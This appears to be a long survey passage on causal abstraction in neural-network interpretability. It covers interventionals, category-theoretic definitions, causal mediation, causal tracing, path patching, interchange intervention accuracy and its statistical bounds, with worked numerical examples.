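A constructive abstraction assigns each neuron to at most one high-level variable. This is impossible in the small network with inputs p and q, because both neurons depend on both inputs. No intervention on a single neuron changes p without also changing q. Suppose the input is (0, 1), where h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94, and we want to change p to 1 and leave q alone. We might set h1 to 0.60, its value when p and q are both 1, and leave h2 at 0.94. The output is then −0.26, so the answer stays "false" when it should be "true". If we read p and q back from the new activations, p is 0.88 and q is 0.68, although both should be 1.

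To make the intervention we want, we first compute the activations as usual, which gives (−0.34, 0.94). We re-express them in terms of p and q, which gives (0, 1), and overwrite p with 1. Converting back gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

This operation changes both neurons without setting them to fixed values. On the input (0, 0), the same change to p gives h1 the value 0.94 instead of 0.60. Geiger and colleagues therefore generalise interventions. An ordinary intervention, which they call a hard intervention, replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with some other rule. An interventional takes the existing mechanisms and returns edited ones, so the result can depend on what the existing mechanisms would have done.

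Interventionals include every way of turning a model into another model with the same variables, and many of them do not set a variable to a value. For example, suppose Y is true when a digit X exceeds 5, and an interventional negates Y's rule. Applying it once makes Y true when X is 5 or less, and applying it again restores the original rule. Setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once, so negating the rule cannot be a way of setting Y.

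Geiger and colleagues call a set of operations an intervention algebra if the operations combine exactly as hard interventions do. Hard interventions on different variables can be applied in any order, and when two act on the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Changes to the digits of a number also combine this way. For example, setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 and the units digit to 5 gives 495 in either order, and if we set the tens digit twice, only the second change counts. The digits therefore behave like separate variables, even though the model stores a single number. Geiger and colleagues prove that any set of operations with these two properties matches the hard interventions on some set of variables, which is why a direction in activation space can count as a variable.

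A bijective translation supplies such operations. It is a map τ that pairs the states of a model one-to-one with states in new variables, so that no information disappears. The new variables get the mechanisms

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

where v* is a state in the new variables and F stands for the original mechanisms. To apply F*, convert v* back to the original variables with τ⁻¹, apply the original mechanisms, and convert the result with τ. Geiger and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original, provided that we match each hard intervention on the new variables with the interventional that converts, overwrites and converts back. Their own example is a close relative of the small network, and its two new variables simply equal the two inputs.

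Exact transformations can be composed, so we can first translate the network into new variables and then cluster those. A layer whose concepts share neurons can therefore have a constructive abstraction once we describe it along suitable directions, and distributed alignment search trains a rotation to find them. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be, which is why Sutter and colleagues could prove that almost any network implements any algorithm that gives the same answers.

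Even after translation, the match with "p and q" is incomplete, because the answer still goes wrong when p moves too far from 0 or 1. The abstraction is exact only because Geiger and colleagues allow the maps to be undefined, so it covers only the values 0 and 1. No choice of cut-offs would meet Beckers and Halpern's stricter condition, because the boundary between "true" and "false" in the p–q plane is a slanted line, which separate cut-offs for p and q cannot reproduce.

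### Abstraction in category theory

The definitions above all contain the same kind of equation, in which two ways of going from the low-level model to the high-level model give the same result. Category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes by how they combine, has a general concept for this. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses this concept to show how the definitions are related.

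They start from the queries that people put to a model. One query might be the distribution of the outputs for a given input, and another might be the same distribution after an intervention on some variable Z. Let Q_L be a query to the low-level model and Q_H the matching query to the high-level model. An abstraction must satisfy

τ(Q_L(input)) = Q_H(τ(input))

for every matched pair. We can answer the low-level query and translate the answer, or translate the input and answer the high-level query. Mathematicians call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation.

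The map between queries can run in either direction. An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones, as ω does. This suits interventions with specific values, because many low-level interventions can have the same high-level counterpart. For example, about 573 million patterns of 33 votes contain exactly 20 in favour, and setting a group's votes to any of them corresponds to setting its total to 20. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to one low-level query. "Set the group total", with the value left open, corresponds to "set votes 1 to 33". Lorenz and Tull show that a downward abstraction generally gives rise to an upward one once we fill in the values.

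| Earlier definition | Queries that have to match | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | interventions with specific values | upward |
| Constructive abstraction | interventions on chosen variables, with values left open | downward |
| Interchange abstraction | interventions that give a variable the value it has on another input | downward |
| Counterfactual abstraction | joint questions about the same case under several interventions, such as how one voter would have voted under each campaign | downward |

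Strong abstraction is an exact transformation with extra conditions. Lorenz and Tull also formalize distributed abstraction, in which the high-level variables correspond to directions shared among neurons. Interchange abstraction is weaker than constructive abstraction because it covers only values that the network produces on some input. It still rules out the "if x1 is at least x2" model of the max network, because the values 5 and 0 came from a real input.

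Their framework also suggests a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which the queries must match and each mechanism of the high-level model must also match a piece of the low-level model. In the max network, the rule for the gap would have to match y1 and y2, and the rule for the output would have to match y3 and z together. According to Lorenz and Tull, the definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, once corrected, amounts to this stricter notion. They do not yet know how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

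The same equations apply outside causal modelling. Lorenz and Tull extend them to quantum circuits, aiming to explain trained circuits with ordinary causal models. They do not say which notion of abstraction a researcher should use on a given problem, and they note that the field has no consensus on this.

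## Causal mediation: effects that pass through a component

Under every definition of abstraction, researchers need a candidate algorithm to compare with the network before they can begin testing. Causal mediation analysis, a special case of causal abstraction, requires less. It measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one chosen part of the network, and researchers often use it to find which parts to investigate.

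### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, the headache leads them to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, separates the drug's own effect from the effect that runs through the aspirin. The aspirin is the mediator, M. Let Y(a, M(b)) be the outcome when the input is a and the mediator has the value it would take on input b. For a change from an old input to a new one, the definitions are:

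total effect = Y(new, M(new)) − Y(old, M(old))

natural direct effect = Y(new, M(old)) − Y(old, M(old))

natural indirect effect = Y(old, M(new)) − Y(old, M(old))

The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have under the new input.

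An invented network has an input x and a mediator m = 2x. One version outputs x + m, and the other outputs ReLU(x + m − 1). The input changes from 0 to 1.

| Run | x | m | x + m | ReLU(x + m − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| New input, old mediator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old input, new mediator | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the linear version, the direct effect (1) and the indirect effect (2) add up to the total effect (3). In the ReLU version they are 0 and 1, but the total effect is 2. Pearl proves a relation that holds in both cases:

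total effect (old → new) = indirect effect (old → new) − direct effect (new → old)

In the ReLU version, changing x from 1 back to 0 while m stays at 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the direct effect of the reverse change is −1. Subtracting this from the indirect effect of 1 gives the total effect, 1 − (−1) = 2. In a linear model, reversing a change flips the sign of its effect, which is why the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

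Direct and indirect effects can depend heavily on the starting point. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Treatment cures this patient, yet the natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too.

Natural effects are hard to measure in patients because an experimenter would have to observe the same person both treated and untreated. In a network, activation patching measures the indirect effect by running the network on the old input (the base) and inserting the activation from the new input (the source).

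### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to GPT-2 language models. Given "The nurse said that", one model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For professions that people associate with men, such as "doctor", they substituted "woman".

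To find the neurons responsible, they kept the word "nurse" and, at that word's position, patched in activations from the run with "man". They averaged over prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in an untrained copy. Patching the roughly 4% of neurons with the strongest individual effects matched the effect of patching all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the embedding layer, which holds the initial vector for each word, and the first layer after it.

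That concentration is less striking than it sounds, because patching every neuron in the embedding layer is the same as changing the word. That layer holds one thirteenth of the neurons, so about 8% of them must always be enough to reproduce the full effect.

The individual effects of all the neurons summed to 4.0, far below 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap could come from their measure, because ratios multiply. If two neurons each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, an effect of 8.

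Vig et al. (2020) studied attention heads with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapping "she" for "he" and comparing the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Patching only 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads selected by a step-by-step search were in layers 4 and 5. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect, so the heads worked mostly independently. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed, and whether the effect looked concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

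### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation to look for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, they record the residual stream at every layer and token position.
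2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one state, at one layer and one position, to its clean value. The rest of the network computes as usual.

The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one, and the indirect effect of a state is the restored probability minus the corrupted one. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. States just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs had effects of up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

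To separate the routes by which a restored state acts, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their corrupted values and then restored states as before. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. The early states therefore work through the MLPs in the middle layers.

Restoring one component often has too small an effect to measure. In GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) restored MLP or attention outputs ten layers at a time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also restored several neighbouring layers at once, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found the same early and late sites in all four models. Restoring more layers at once gives a clearer signal but a less precise location. The location found is also not necessarily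 the best place to intervene for other purposes. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that causal tracing does not accurately identify the best layers to edit when changing a stored fact.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result does not show which later components use its output. Path patching changes the head's output along chosen routes only. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study indirect object identification in GPT-2 small:

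1. They run the model on a sentence from the task and on the same sentence with three unrelated names.
2. They run the first sentence again and choose one head and one receiver. The receiver gets the head's output from the second sentence, through the residual stream and the MLPs. Other heads on the way keep their original outputs.
3. Everything after the receiver computes as usual, and they measure how far the score of the correct name falls relative to the other name.

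With the model's final scores as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the correct name's score. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers because they attend mostly to the correct name and copy it to the output. Patching two other heads had the opposite effect, so those heads normally lower the correct name's score. The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver. A query is the part of a head's input that determines which positions it attends to. With this receiver, they found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

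Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their trick is to copy the network's input until each path has its own copy. If the invented network also passes x and m straight to the output, the output is ReLU(x + m − 1) + m + x, which we can rewrite with four copies of x:

output = ReLU(2·x3 + x2 − 1) + 2·x1 + x0

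When every copy is 1, the output is 5. Setting only x3 to 0 changes the path through m and then the ReLU, which lowers the output to 3. Patching m as a whole sets both x1 and x3 to 0, which lowers the output to 1. Half of m's effect therefore passes through the ReLU. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this calculation matches Pearl's path-specific effect, in which some routes carry the new input and the rest carry the old one.

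They used it to test a well-known account of induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, GPT-2 predicts "athan". In this account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses the marks to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed it. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on information about the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%, so the original account had identified real components but left out much of the information they use.

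### Causes that single interventions miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two problems for these methods. The first is overdetermination. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one of the rocks is removed, so removing one cause at a time suggests that neither matters. The same structure occurs in a network when a component acts as an OR gate, meaning it is active when either of two other components is active.

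Patching results depend on the direction of the patch. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does. The table shows the output of three gates, each with two inputs that are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Clean run | One input noised | Corrupted run | One input denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
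| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one component at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate, because either input is enough to produce the output. Denoising one at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate, because the output requires both. In Pearl's example, the patient's response is an AND gate whose inputs are the drug and the aspirin.

A related case is preemption, in which a second cause acts only when the first is absent. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, heads that take over the copying when the researchers disable the usual ones. Mueller expects ablation to find the first cause and miss the backup. But ablation can find the first cause only if the backup compensates incompletely, since a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged and hide both. Path patching to the final scores avoids the problem because the backup heads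 keep their original outputs.

The second problem is that one event can depend on another, and that event on a third, without the first depending on the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder, and survival depends on ducking, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. The boulder's total effect on survival is therefore zero. Similarly, an attention head in a network can strongly affect a second head, which strongly affects the answer, while the first has almost no effect on the answer.

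Mueller illustrates this with a circuit from Pythia 70M for continuing numbered lists. The circuit included a component in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but did not show how that component arose. Mueller then measured effects on the component itself instead of on the answer, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. The search also found components that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the particular texts used. Including every local dependence of this kind would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

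### Remedies and their cost

Patching every combination of components is the sure way to find redundant causes, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Mueller therefore suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. When two components are interchangeable, a greedy method that removes components can drop either one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such choices help explain why circuits they extracted for the same task differed in structure but worked interchangeably.

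Patching in both directions takes much less computation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran noising and denoising searches on GPT-2 small. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find contribute additively. In indirect object identification, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads back each other up. This classification works only if the two searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, additive connections end up in the wrong class. The combined circuits captured more of the important components than circuits from noising alone, but reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

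Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks usually have additive effects. The OR gates are some evidence that such overdetermination occurs, although a contribution too small to pass the search's threshold would look the same.

Faster approximations can make the problem worse. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each component, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, but an OR gate with both inputs active barely responds to a small change in either. Chen and colleagues found that gradient-based noising misses OR gates completely, while slower searches usually keep one of the inputs.

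### Choosing the mediator

All these results also depend on what counts as a component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the options and gives an example of why the choice matters. A model refuses a request, and we want to know whether it did so because the request was toxic or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group.

Patching a layer's whole state at one token can locate the information that determines the output, but that state may contain more than one concept. Patching attention heads shows which of them moved the information between positions. Neurons are easy to test one by one, but many are polysemantic, so patching one can change several concepts at once.

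A subspace can separate toxicity from the mention of a group. If one direction carries toxicity, a researcher can patch its value from a harmless request that mentions the same group and see whether the model still refuses. Finding the direction usually requires a hypothesis about what the model represents, and Mueller points out that a poor score on such a test does not show how the hypothesis is wrong.

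Learned features avoid the need for a hypothesis. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, then try to work out what each direction means. The components in the Pythia example were such features. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of computing power, and its dictionary may no longer fit the model after retraining or editing.

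## Interchange interventions and degrees of abstraction

Mediation analysis measures how much a component contributes to the answer, but it does not test claims about what the component represents. To test such a claim, we need to predict what each patch should do if the claim is true, and we get that prediction from a candidate algorithm. An interchange intervention patches part of the network with its value from a second input and makes the matching change to the paired variable in the algorithm. If the two then give different outputs, the claim fails for that pair of inputs.

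### One intervention, step by step

In hierarchical equality, the both-equalities algorithm answers "true" if the left equality and the right equality agree. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), where the left equality is true, the right equality is false and the answer is "false". Suppose the source is (D, E, F, F), where the left equality is false. If we run the algorithm on the base but insert the source's left equality, both equalities are false, so the answer becomes "true". The network must also answer "true" when we run it on the base and insert the source's activations at the part we believe carries the left equality. The source's answer is also "false", so the network cannot pass by ignoring the patch or by repeating the source's answer.

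A small version of the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand shows this in numbers. Each object is a single number (A = 1, B = 2, C = 5, D = 4, E = 6, F = 3), and the first row has four neurons:

ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4), ReLU(x4 − x3)

The first two add up to the gap between the first two objects, and the last two add up to the gap between the other two. Later layers compute

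score = |left gap − right gap| − 0.9 × (left gap + right gap)

and the answer is "false" if the score is above zero. (The paper attaches this score to the answer "true", but it is positive when exactly one pair matches, so the labels must be the other way round.)

| Run | Left gap | Right gap | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | false |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | false |
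| Base, with the first two neurons from the source | 2 | 3 | −3.5 | true |

The value 2 counts as "left equality false" because it came from an input where the left equality is false, so we never had to decide which gaps count as false. To use interchange interventions, researchers therefore need to specify only which neurons belong to which variable and how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's. If two inputs produced the same activations but different values of the variable, no consistent translation from activations to values would exist and the abstraction would fail.

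In the original network, each object is one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs. An experimenter can also take the left equality from one source and the right equality from another, which gives 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the network against the algorithm, and the match is exact.

### An early test on language inference

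Trained networks rarely match a high-level causal model so neatly. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions to study how BERT decides whether one sentence implies another. Each of their 2,678 examples contains two sentences that differ in one word, with one word more general than the other. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" reverses the direction, so "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers".

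A short algorithm solves every example. It stores which of the two words is more general in a variable called lexrel, reverses lexrel if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result.

After training on a standard dataset, BERT was right on 94.4% of the examples without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. It had apparently learned the relations between words and ignored the negation, which is unsurprising because only 38 of the training examples had a negation in both sentences. After the researchers trained it further on some of the negated examples, it reached 90.0% on negated examples whose swapped words had not appeared in that extra training, and its accuracy on the standard dataset fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%.

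This behaviour fits the algorithm, but it does not show that BERT stores lexrel anywhere. An interchange intervention can test that. Suppose the base is "not holding plants" followed by "not holding flowers", where the first sentence implies the second, and the source is "holding flowers" followed by "holding plants". In the source, the second sentence has the more general noun. If we insert this value of lexrel into the base, "not" reverses it and the implication disappears. So if BERT stores lexrel and uses it as the algorithm does, patching the activations that carry it from the source into the base should change BERT's answer.

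Geiger and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT mirrored the algorithm in this way on large subsets of the examples, hence "partially" in their title. Almost any algorithm will match a network on some subset, so the size of the subset matters a great deal. The examples where the match fails can also help researchers improve the algorithm.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

In 2022 Geiger and other colleagues proposed a score for all the pairs together, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

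IIA = share of pairs (base, source) for which network(base ← source) = algorithm(base ← source)

Here network(base ← source) is the network's answer on the base after the patch, and algorithm(base ← source) is the algorithm's answer after the matching change. If the base and the source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, so IIA is how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

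An IIA of 50% or even 100% can be worthless. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly and we test whether some part of it carries the left equality. The table shows the IIA for four things the part might contain, under three ways of choosing the base and source pairs. The source never shares an object with the base, and each equality is true half the time unless otherwise noted in the column heading.

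| What the part contains | Pairs drawn at random | Left equality always differs between base and source | Left equality always false in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left equality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing that the network uses | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The first object only | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everything in the layer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis typically scores about 50%. The pair in the worked example belongs in the last column. It cannot distinguish a part that carries the left equality from one that carries only the first object, because putting D before the base's second A also makes the first two objects differ. A source such as (D, D, E, E) does distinguish them. If we drew objects at random from a large set without balancing the truth values, both equalities would almost always be false, and all four rows would score close to 100%.

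Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a measured example of a high baseline. The low-level model is a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the high-level model is a smaller version that keeps 256 of the 512 neurons in one hidden layer. In each test, every kept neuron has some probability of taking its value from another image in both networks. The score is how often the two networks then predict the same digit.

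| How the smaller network was made | 10% of neurons swapped on average | 50% swapped on average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge neurons with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With mild swaps, even a random choice of neurons gives 95% agreement, so a score of 0.98 is weak evidence that the chosen neurons are the right ones. With severe swaps, no method comes close to 0.90. Neither column is the true score, because each measures how well the two networks agree under a different kind of disturbance. A report of IIA is therefore incomplete without the rule for choosing pairs and the score of a random choice of neurons.

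### Approximate abstraction

IIA is one way to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. An exact abstraction requires the translated low-level state to equal the high-level state after every pair of matching interventions. Geiger and colleagues turn this yes-or-no condition into a number with three ingredients:

- a similarity measure, which compares the two states after one intervention,
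- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how often each one counts,
- a summary statistic, such as the average, which combines the results.

For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, the distribution covers interchange interventions, and the statistic is the average.

They illustrate the definition with addition. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. To translate a low-level number into a high-level one, we drop the units, so 27 becomes 20 and 35 becomes 30. The low-level sum is 62, which becomes 60, while the high-level model gives 20 + 30 = 50. The error is 10 because the units, 7 and 5, produce a carry. With 21 and 35 there is no carry, and both calculations give 50.

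If all units digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 combinations produce a carry, so the average error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. (The formula in the paper keeps the units and drops the tens, but the error is 4.5 either way.) Other choices give very different verdicts on the same two models:

| Summary of the error | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 |
| Median | 0 |
| Largest | 10 |
| Share of sums with no error | 55% |
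| Average, if units digits are only 0 to 4 | 0 |

The similarity measure can matter as much. Under severe swaps, one abstraction in Asiaee scored 0.674 when judged by whether the predicted digits matched, and 0.578 when judged by comparing the predicted probabilities. That difference was larger than sampling error could explain. With milder swaps, the two scores differed by no more than sampling error.

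### Average or worst case

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2019 to use the largest error over all allowed interventions, which needs no probability distribution. If the largest error is small, the error is small for every allowed intervention. But this measure is coarse for neural networks. When each pair is scored only as a match or a mismatch, one mismatch among a million pairs gives the worst possible score, so the measure only shows whether the abstraction is exact.

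Sampling also cannot establish the worst case, because the sample may miss the interventions where the explanation does worst. If an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of interventions, it takes about 3/p random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 3,000 draws if p is 1 in 1,000.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) checked this reasoning on transformers that they compiled from a known program. For each number in a list, the program counts how many of the others are smaller. They compared the program with a false explanation that goes wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of interventions needed to expose the false explanation grew in proportion to the length of the list and did not depend on the size of the transformer.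 This is good news for large models, but only if the failure is not too rare under the chosen distribution, because an average can look excellent while the network reliably departs from the algorithm on one uncommon kind of input.

### What a comparison of outputs misses

IIA uses only the algorithm's answer after the intervention. As Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, it never depends directly on the algorithm's variables, mechanisms or causal graph. Two algorithms that give the same answers after the same interventions therefore get the same IIA. If we replace only the left equality, the both-equalities algorithm and the left-only algorithm always agree, so no number of such tests can show whether the network also has a separate variable for the right equality.

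Muratore and Mathis take this to mean they can do without the algorithm. In one of their tasks, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the variable is the position of the correct option. For example, a question about the colour of coconuts has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. If we insert the position from a question whose fourth option is correct, the model should answer "A". We can state that prediction using only the list of labels and the rule "take the source's position", without saying how the model finds the correct option. This is convenient for locating a variable, but it also shows that a high IIA confirms little of an algorithm.

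Méloux and colleagues tested the weakness more broadly, using ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, including a gas of 128 particles, a predator–prey population, a 1970s processor and one of their compiled transformers. They compared more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity, such as prediction error and probe accuracy. Measures based on causal abstraction were the best at telling correct explanations from deliberately broken ones.

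Six further experiments each included a specific flaw that ordinary observation would miss. In the third, the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 2, the inserted value is m = 4 in the system and m = 6 in the explanation, but z becomes 7 in both. The outputs match for every pair of base and source, so IIA is perfect.

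| Flaw in the explanation | Should IIA catch it, given its definition? | Did it in the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that scales the output | no | no |
| Leaves out a backup path that only unusual states activate | no | no |
| Wrong intermediate value, corrected in the next step | no | no |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | yes | yes |
| Wrong rule for an intermediate value that no input produces | no | yes |
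| Treats a cause as a side effect | yes | no |

The last two rows are odd because the benchmark's version of IIA seems to differ from the definition. An interchange intervention inserts only values that some input produces, so it should never insert the value in the fifth experiment. In the sixth, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, and the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 2, inserting m = 5 changes y to 8 in the system but leaves it at 5 in the explanation, which IIA should count as a mismatch. The benchmark's results on these two experiments are therefore weak evidence about the score that interpretability researchers use. The first three rows do not have this problem.

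### Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose replacing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which averages the distance between the two models after matched interventions.

First, CAE uses a fixed translation between values. In the third experiment, it can insert m = 6 into both models, and the system gives z = 9 while the explanation gives z = 7. Second, CAE sometimes adds noise to low-level variables that have no counterpart in the explanation. The explanation implies that this noise makes no difference, so any change in the output counts as error. This step exposes the missing resource and the backup path, which versions of CAE without it missed. The full version caught all six flaws, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems.

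How serious the flaws that only CAE caught are depends on what we want an explanation to capture. The third is a flaw only because the benchmark requires m to be on the same scale in the system and in the explanation. If one unit of m in the system may count as 1.5 units in the explanation, the false explanation becomes an exact abstraction. Activations in a network come with no such scale, so the mismatch matters only when the explanation claims a particular value for m and not just that m distinguishes the right cases. The backup path in the second experiment acts only when someone disturbs two variables that normally stay at rest, so whether it counts against an explanation depends on whether we want the explanation to cover such states.

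CAE is also harder to use because a researcher who draws a high-level value must produce a low-level state that corresponds to it. This is easy in a simulated electronic circuit, where 0 corresponds to roughly 0 volts and 1 to roughly 5 volts. In a language model, usually the only way to find activations that represent "left equality true" is to run an input on which it is true, and intervening with those activations is an interchange intervention.

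The evidence for CAE is also limited. Its inventors designed the tests, only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and most of the systems have no unmapped variables, so the noise step had no effect on them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a translation contrived to fit the system could still pass.

Under certain conditions on how researchers sample interventions, the CAE across several levels of abstraction is at most the sum of the CAEs at each step. For example, if a description of a processor's gates has an error of 0.02 as an account of its transistors, and a description of its instructions has an error of 0.03 as an account of the gates, then the description of the instructions has an error of at most 0.05 as an account of the transistors.

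### How sure a score is

Since researchers estimate IIA from a sample of pairs, it has a margin of error. Asiaee starts from a standard bound. With n independent pairs, chosen before anyone looks at the results, the true score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, except with probability δ. For 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, that is about 4.3 percentage points.

In practice, researchers watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good. This invalidates the formula, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a good score by chance. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, ranges that hold at every sample size at once, so an evaluator can stop at any time. The simplest version spreads the 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points, and its margin at 1,000 pairs is about 9.5 points.

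Researchers also look for failures on purpose, which biases the average. Suppose the network always fails on one kind of pair, which makes up 10% of the intended distribution, and never fails on any other. If a tester devotes 30% of the draws to that kind and takes the other 70% from the intended distribution, that kind will make up 37% of the sample, and the measured failure rate will be 37%. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its intended probability divided by its actual probability. Each failure then counts as 0.10/0.37 ≈ 0.27, and the estimated failure rate returns to 10%. Because some draws always follow the intended distribution, no weight can become very large.

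An argument about betting gives a tighter bound. For each possible value of the true score, we imagine a gambler who bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. At fair odds, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 5%, so we can reject the value once its gambler does so. When nearly every result is a match, gamblers who bet against low scores reach that threshold quickly.

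| Claim | Tests needed, simple bound | Tests needed, betting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network, most variable neurons: score at least 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digit network, merged neurons: score at least 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Digit network, random neurons: score at least 0.90 | 3,549 | 249 |
| GPT-2 small, 13 heads restored: at least 90% of the behaviour recovered | 1,875 | 102 |

The digit results are for mild swaps. The last row covers indirect object identification, where three heads recovered 96.4% of the model's preference for the correct name, compared with 97.2% for all 13.

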